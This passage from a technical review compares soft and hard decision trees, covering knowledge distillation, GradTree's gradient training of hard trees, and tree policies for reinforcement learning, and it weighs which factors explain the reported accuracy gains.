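The average gain over the ten data sets was 3.2 points with random forests as teachers, and the tree became smaller on every data set except EEG. The gain on MNIST with neural teachers was only 0.7 to 1.0 points, similar to the gain for Liu and colleagues' tree without a depth limit.

Some of the larger gains may have little to do with the teacher's knowledge. Li, Bai and colleagues did not prune their trees, so the ordinary tree kept splitting to separate examples with noisy labels. A teacher smooths out this noise, so the rectified tree can stop splitting earlier. Pruning might have given part of the same benefit. Li, Bai and colleagues also report accuracy at the best value of α for each experiment and mention no separate validation set for choosing it, so the gains may look slightly too large.

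### Training a hard tree by gradient descent

Both methods still grow the tree greedily. GradTree, the method in Marton's thesis, instead trains all the splits of a hard tree together.

Every inner node in GradTree stores a weight and a threshold for each feature. Marton calls this a dense representation, because an ordinary node would store only one feature and one threshold. To route an input, the node picks the feature with the highest weight, subtracts the threshold from the input's value for that feature, applies a sigmoid and rounds the result to 0 or 1. The tree is therefore hard and axis-aligned throughout training.

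Rounding and picking a feature would both block the gradient, so GradTree uses a straight-through operator, which skips these two steps when computing the gradient. The forward pass uses the rounded value, while the backward pass uses the slope of the sigmoid.

The iris flower from the first section, a *versicolor* with a petal 4.5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide, can show how one node learns to separate *versicolor* from *virginica*. Suppose the node has a weight of 0.7 on petal width, with a threshold of 1.4 cm, and a weight of 0.3 on petal length, with a threshold of 4.9 cm. The node uses width, which has the larger weight, and computes σ(1.5 − 1.4) = 0.52. This rounds to 1, so the flower goes to the *virginica* leaf, which gives *versicolor* a probability of only 0.1.

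If the other leaf gives *versicolor* 0.9, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the rounded value is 2 × 0.9 × ln 9, or 3.96. Multiplying this by the sigmoid's slope of 0.25 gives 0.99, which determines three changes:

- The gradient for the width threshold is −0.99. With a step size of 0.2, the threshold rises from 1.4 to 1.6 cm, and the flower now goes to the correct leaf.
- The length threshold has a gradient of zero, because the node did not use it.
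- The gradient for each feature's weight is 0.99 times the difference between the flower's value and the threshold, which is 0.10 for width and −0.39 for length. Training shifts weight towards length, whose test would have sent the flower the right way.

The separate thresholds let the node keep a good threshold for length while it tests width, and use that threshold if it later switches to length.

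The straight-through gradient is only an approximation, so a step can increase the loss. Each input also trains only the nodes on its path, whereas in a soft tree it usually affects every node at least slightly. Marton uses momentum and adaptive step sizes to cope with these sparse updates, and tries several random starting points.

Marton compared GradTree with CART on 36 small and medium-sized data sets, using the macro F1 score. This score balances missed cases against false alarms within each class, then averages over the classes.

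| Measure | GradTree, two classes | CART, two classes | GradTree, more classes | CART, more classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 score | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.699 | 0.722 |
| Data sets with the best score of five methods | 13 of 22 | 6 of 22 | 5 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Gap between training and test scores | 0.051 | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.247 |
| Average number of nodes | 54 | 67 | 86 | 76 |

GradTree overfitted much less than CART, but its advantage in test scores was small and disappeared with more than two classes. Marton suggests that the dense representation makes training harder as the numbers of features and classes grow. GradTree took 35 seconds on average, while CART took less than one.

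DNDT (deep neural decision tree) was the only method in this comparison that used soft routing. GradTree scored higher than DNDT on 12 of the 16 data sets where Marton ran both. But DNDT doesn't learn which features to split on, its splits are axis-aligned, and Marton converted it to a hard tree before testing. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how GradTree compares with a soft tree like Frosst and Hinton's.

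Marton's test of forests includes a closer comparison, between GRANDE, a weighted ensemble of hard GradTrees, and NODE, an ensemble of soft oblique trees. GRANDE had a higher F1 score on 14 of 19 data sets. These were all tables, whose columns often measure unrelated things, so single-feature tests may suit them particularly well. NODE could also be at a disadvantage because its trees use the same test at every node on a level.

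### Soft during training, hard in use

Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht (2019), in *End-to-End Learning of Decision Trees and Forests*, use soft routing only during training. They grow an oblique tree one node at a time and then adjust all its nodes together. The steepness of the sigmoids starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 after every pass through the data, so the soft tree gradually approaches the hard tree used for prediction.

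They also prove that as the steepness grows without limit, the loss approaches the average entropy of the leaves, with each leaf weighted by its number of examples. For a single split, minimizing this average is the same as maximizing information gain, a standard greedy criterion for growing hard trees. Their loss therefore extends that criterion to the whole tree.

Raising the steepness made a large difference on some datasets. After 45 passes, a forest's hard predictions on Letter were 95.5% accurate with the increase and 84.7% without it. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits, they were 96.7% accurate with it and 94.1% without. On MNIST, the increase slightly lowered accuracy, from 98.1% to 97.4%. Hehn and colleagues don't report the soft predictions of the same forests, so some of the difference may come from better training rather than a smaller loss of accuracy in hardening. Still, the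 Letter result suggests that hardening may sometimes lose more accuracy than it did for the image classifiers discussed earlier.

Hehn and colleagues also compared their forests with the soft forests that Kontschieder and colleagues trained without learned features. Both used oblique splits, the same number of trees and the same maximum depth. The soft forests were more accurate on Letter and USPS, and the hard ones on MNIST. On Letter, a soft forest evaluates 71,610 splits per prediction, while a hard one evaluates at most 700.

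This comparison nearly isolates the effect of soft routing, but the forests were also trained differently. Hehn and colleagues grew each tree greedily and trained it separately, whereas the soft forests started with full trees. The mixed result suggests that soft routing can improve a forest's accuracy, but not reliably.

Hard routing also works well when the nodes are more powerful. Hehn and colleagues put a small convolutional network at each node of a single tree with at most ten leaves. The tree sent each input down one path and reached 98.2% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 96.76% for Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree of 256 leaves. As in the experiments of Tanno and colleagues, learned features seem to matter more than how the tree routes its inputs.

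### Hard trees that control an agent

Reinforcement learning is a harder setting for GradTree because the training data change whenever the policy does. Changing one split near the root can change the agent's actions in many states, and those actions then lead it to new states.

SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, uses a GradTree as the policy in proximal policy optimization. An ordinary neural network estimates future rewards during training, since this part doesn't need to be readable. As training goes on, they collect more steps between updates and use larger batches to stabilize the tree. They shrink the feature weights and leaf values slightly at each optimization step so that early choices don't become too hard to reverse. They don't shrink the thresholds, because the correct threshold may be large.

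SYMPOL trains the same tree that people later read, so no performance is lost in conversion. It still scored far below the network on LunarLander.

In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) train decision trees without taking a gradient through the tree. They run the current tree, calculate how its action probabilities should change in each state, and fit a new regression tree to the changed probabilities. They keep the new tree only if it improves the loss. They limited their trees to 16 leaves and compared them with trees of the same size from VIPER, a method that imitates a trained network.

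On CartPole, the directly trained hard tree averaged 494 and VIPER's tree averaged 367. VIPER's teacher network averaged only 306, which probably limited the tree that imitated it. On a version of Pendulum with two actions, the teacher was good, and VIPER did much better than the directly trained tree, scoring −207 against −628. Training a hard tree directly therefore removes the need for a good teacher, but it can still fail on a task where imitation works.

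Recent work still uses imitation. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated grid by changing how equipment connects within substations. They then fitted a hard tree with 100 leaves to the network's choices in states where at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit.

The tree chose the network's top action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. When the tree controlled the grid, it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network did worse because it had not finished learning and sometimes drew a worse action at random, whereas the tree always takes its preferred action. The comparison would be fairer if the network also always took its top action.

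The policy may also be simpler than the tree's 100 leaves suggest. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always recommends the same change to one substation. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't test an agent that takes only this action, so it is unclear how much the rest of the tree contributes. The tree also relies mainly on how the equipment is connected, whereas the network relies mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded. This makes the tree a doubtful explanation of the network, though it may still be a useful controller.

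Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted hard trees of up to 1,024 leaves to networks for ten control tasks. Most of the trees came close to their teachers' scores. The clearest failures were on two simulated walking and running tasks, where the trees scored 1,815 and 5,023 against their teachers' 3,917 and 8,898. On LunarLander, the tree scored 233 and its teacher 149, so hard trees can evidently land the spacecraft if they are large enough. Marton and colleagues' trees scored below −100 on this task, but they had far fewer leaves and probably much less training data.

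Large trees are hard to read, so Ringer and Tokic then pruned them. Their most successful method removes the nodes that the agent visits least often, runs the smaller tree, and undoes the change if the reward falls too far. In a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, it cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 while the reward fell from 237 to 206. Some larger trees produced during pruning scored much lower, including one with 116 leaves that scored 138. The 32-leaf tree's score may be partly luck, because rewards vary widely between episodes and the same benchmark guided the pruning and measured the result. Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and did not test the trees with users.

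### Separating the causes

Few of these comparisons change only one thing at a time. The following come closest:

| Possible cause | Closest comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | The same kind of tree with and without a teacher, in Liu and colleagues, Li, Bai and colleagues, and Frosst and Hinton | Gains of about 1 to 3 points on MNIST |
| Soft routing in prediction | The same trees before and after hardening, in Nauta and colleagues | A loss of at most about 0.15 points |
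| Oblique splits | Hard trees with the same size limit, in the bridge study's synthetic test | A gain of 2.65 points |

The evidence on soft targets is the most consistent, because it covers both hard and soft trees. It doesn't fully isolate their effect, though, since Liu and colleagues also changed the splitting criterion, and Li, Bai and colleagues changed the stopping rule. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* reports a cleaner experiment on a related kind of student, a network of logic gates that is hard in use. The experiment fixes the student's architecture and varies only the teacher's influence and the temperature. Across all the paper's experiments, distillation raised accuracy by up to 15% on some of the 20 data sets, but the benefit varied widely.

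Hardening tests measure only how soft routing affects a finished tree's predictions. Soft routing may help more during training, where it lets gradient descent adjust every split. GradTree is evidence that a tree can also learn without soft routing, but its splits are axis-aligned, so it differs from Frosst and Hinton's tree in both routing and split type, and comparing the two can't separate these effects. Dahlin and colleagues' comparison of soft and hard trees has the same problem.

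The value of oblique splits seems to depend heavily on the data. The 2.65-point gain in the bridge study comes from one small test with two features. On MNIST, Hehn and colleagues' hard oblique tree needed a depth of only 4 to beat every earlier method they compared it with, including ordinary axis-aligned trees. Some of those methods also used oblique splits, so better training must explain part of this result. Still, the result shows that a hard tree can be shallow and fairly accurate on images.

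Soft trees may need fewer nodes because their splits are oblique rather than because they are soft, which would weaken a common argument for them. Cinquin and colleagues, citing İrsoy and colleagues, write that a shallow soft tree can match a deep hard one. But *Using Oblique Decision Trees for the Morphological Classification of Galaxies* notes that hard oblique trees also generally need far fewer nodes than axis-aligned ones.

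Soft routing makes a tree's output smooth. A soft tree with one internal node and leaf values of 0 and 1 can reproduce σ(x) exactly. A hard tree with constant leaf values can only produce steps, so it needs at least ten leaves to stay within 0.05 of σ(x) everywhere. Smoothness matters when the output is a temperature, a motor command or a probability that someone will use directly. It matters much less when only the most probable class counts, because a hard oblique split gives the same straight boundary.

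A hard oblique tree is easier for people to read than a soft tree because it has the same kind of filters but sends each input down only one path. Hehn and colleagues made the filters easier to read by penalizing differences between the weights of neighbouring pixels. On a set of clothing images, this produced recognisable outlines of coats and trousers without lowering accuracy, although they chose the clearest filters to show. If even one filter is too much to read, a directly trained axis-aligned tree is the better choice.
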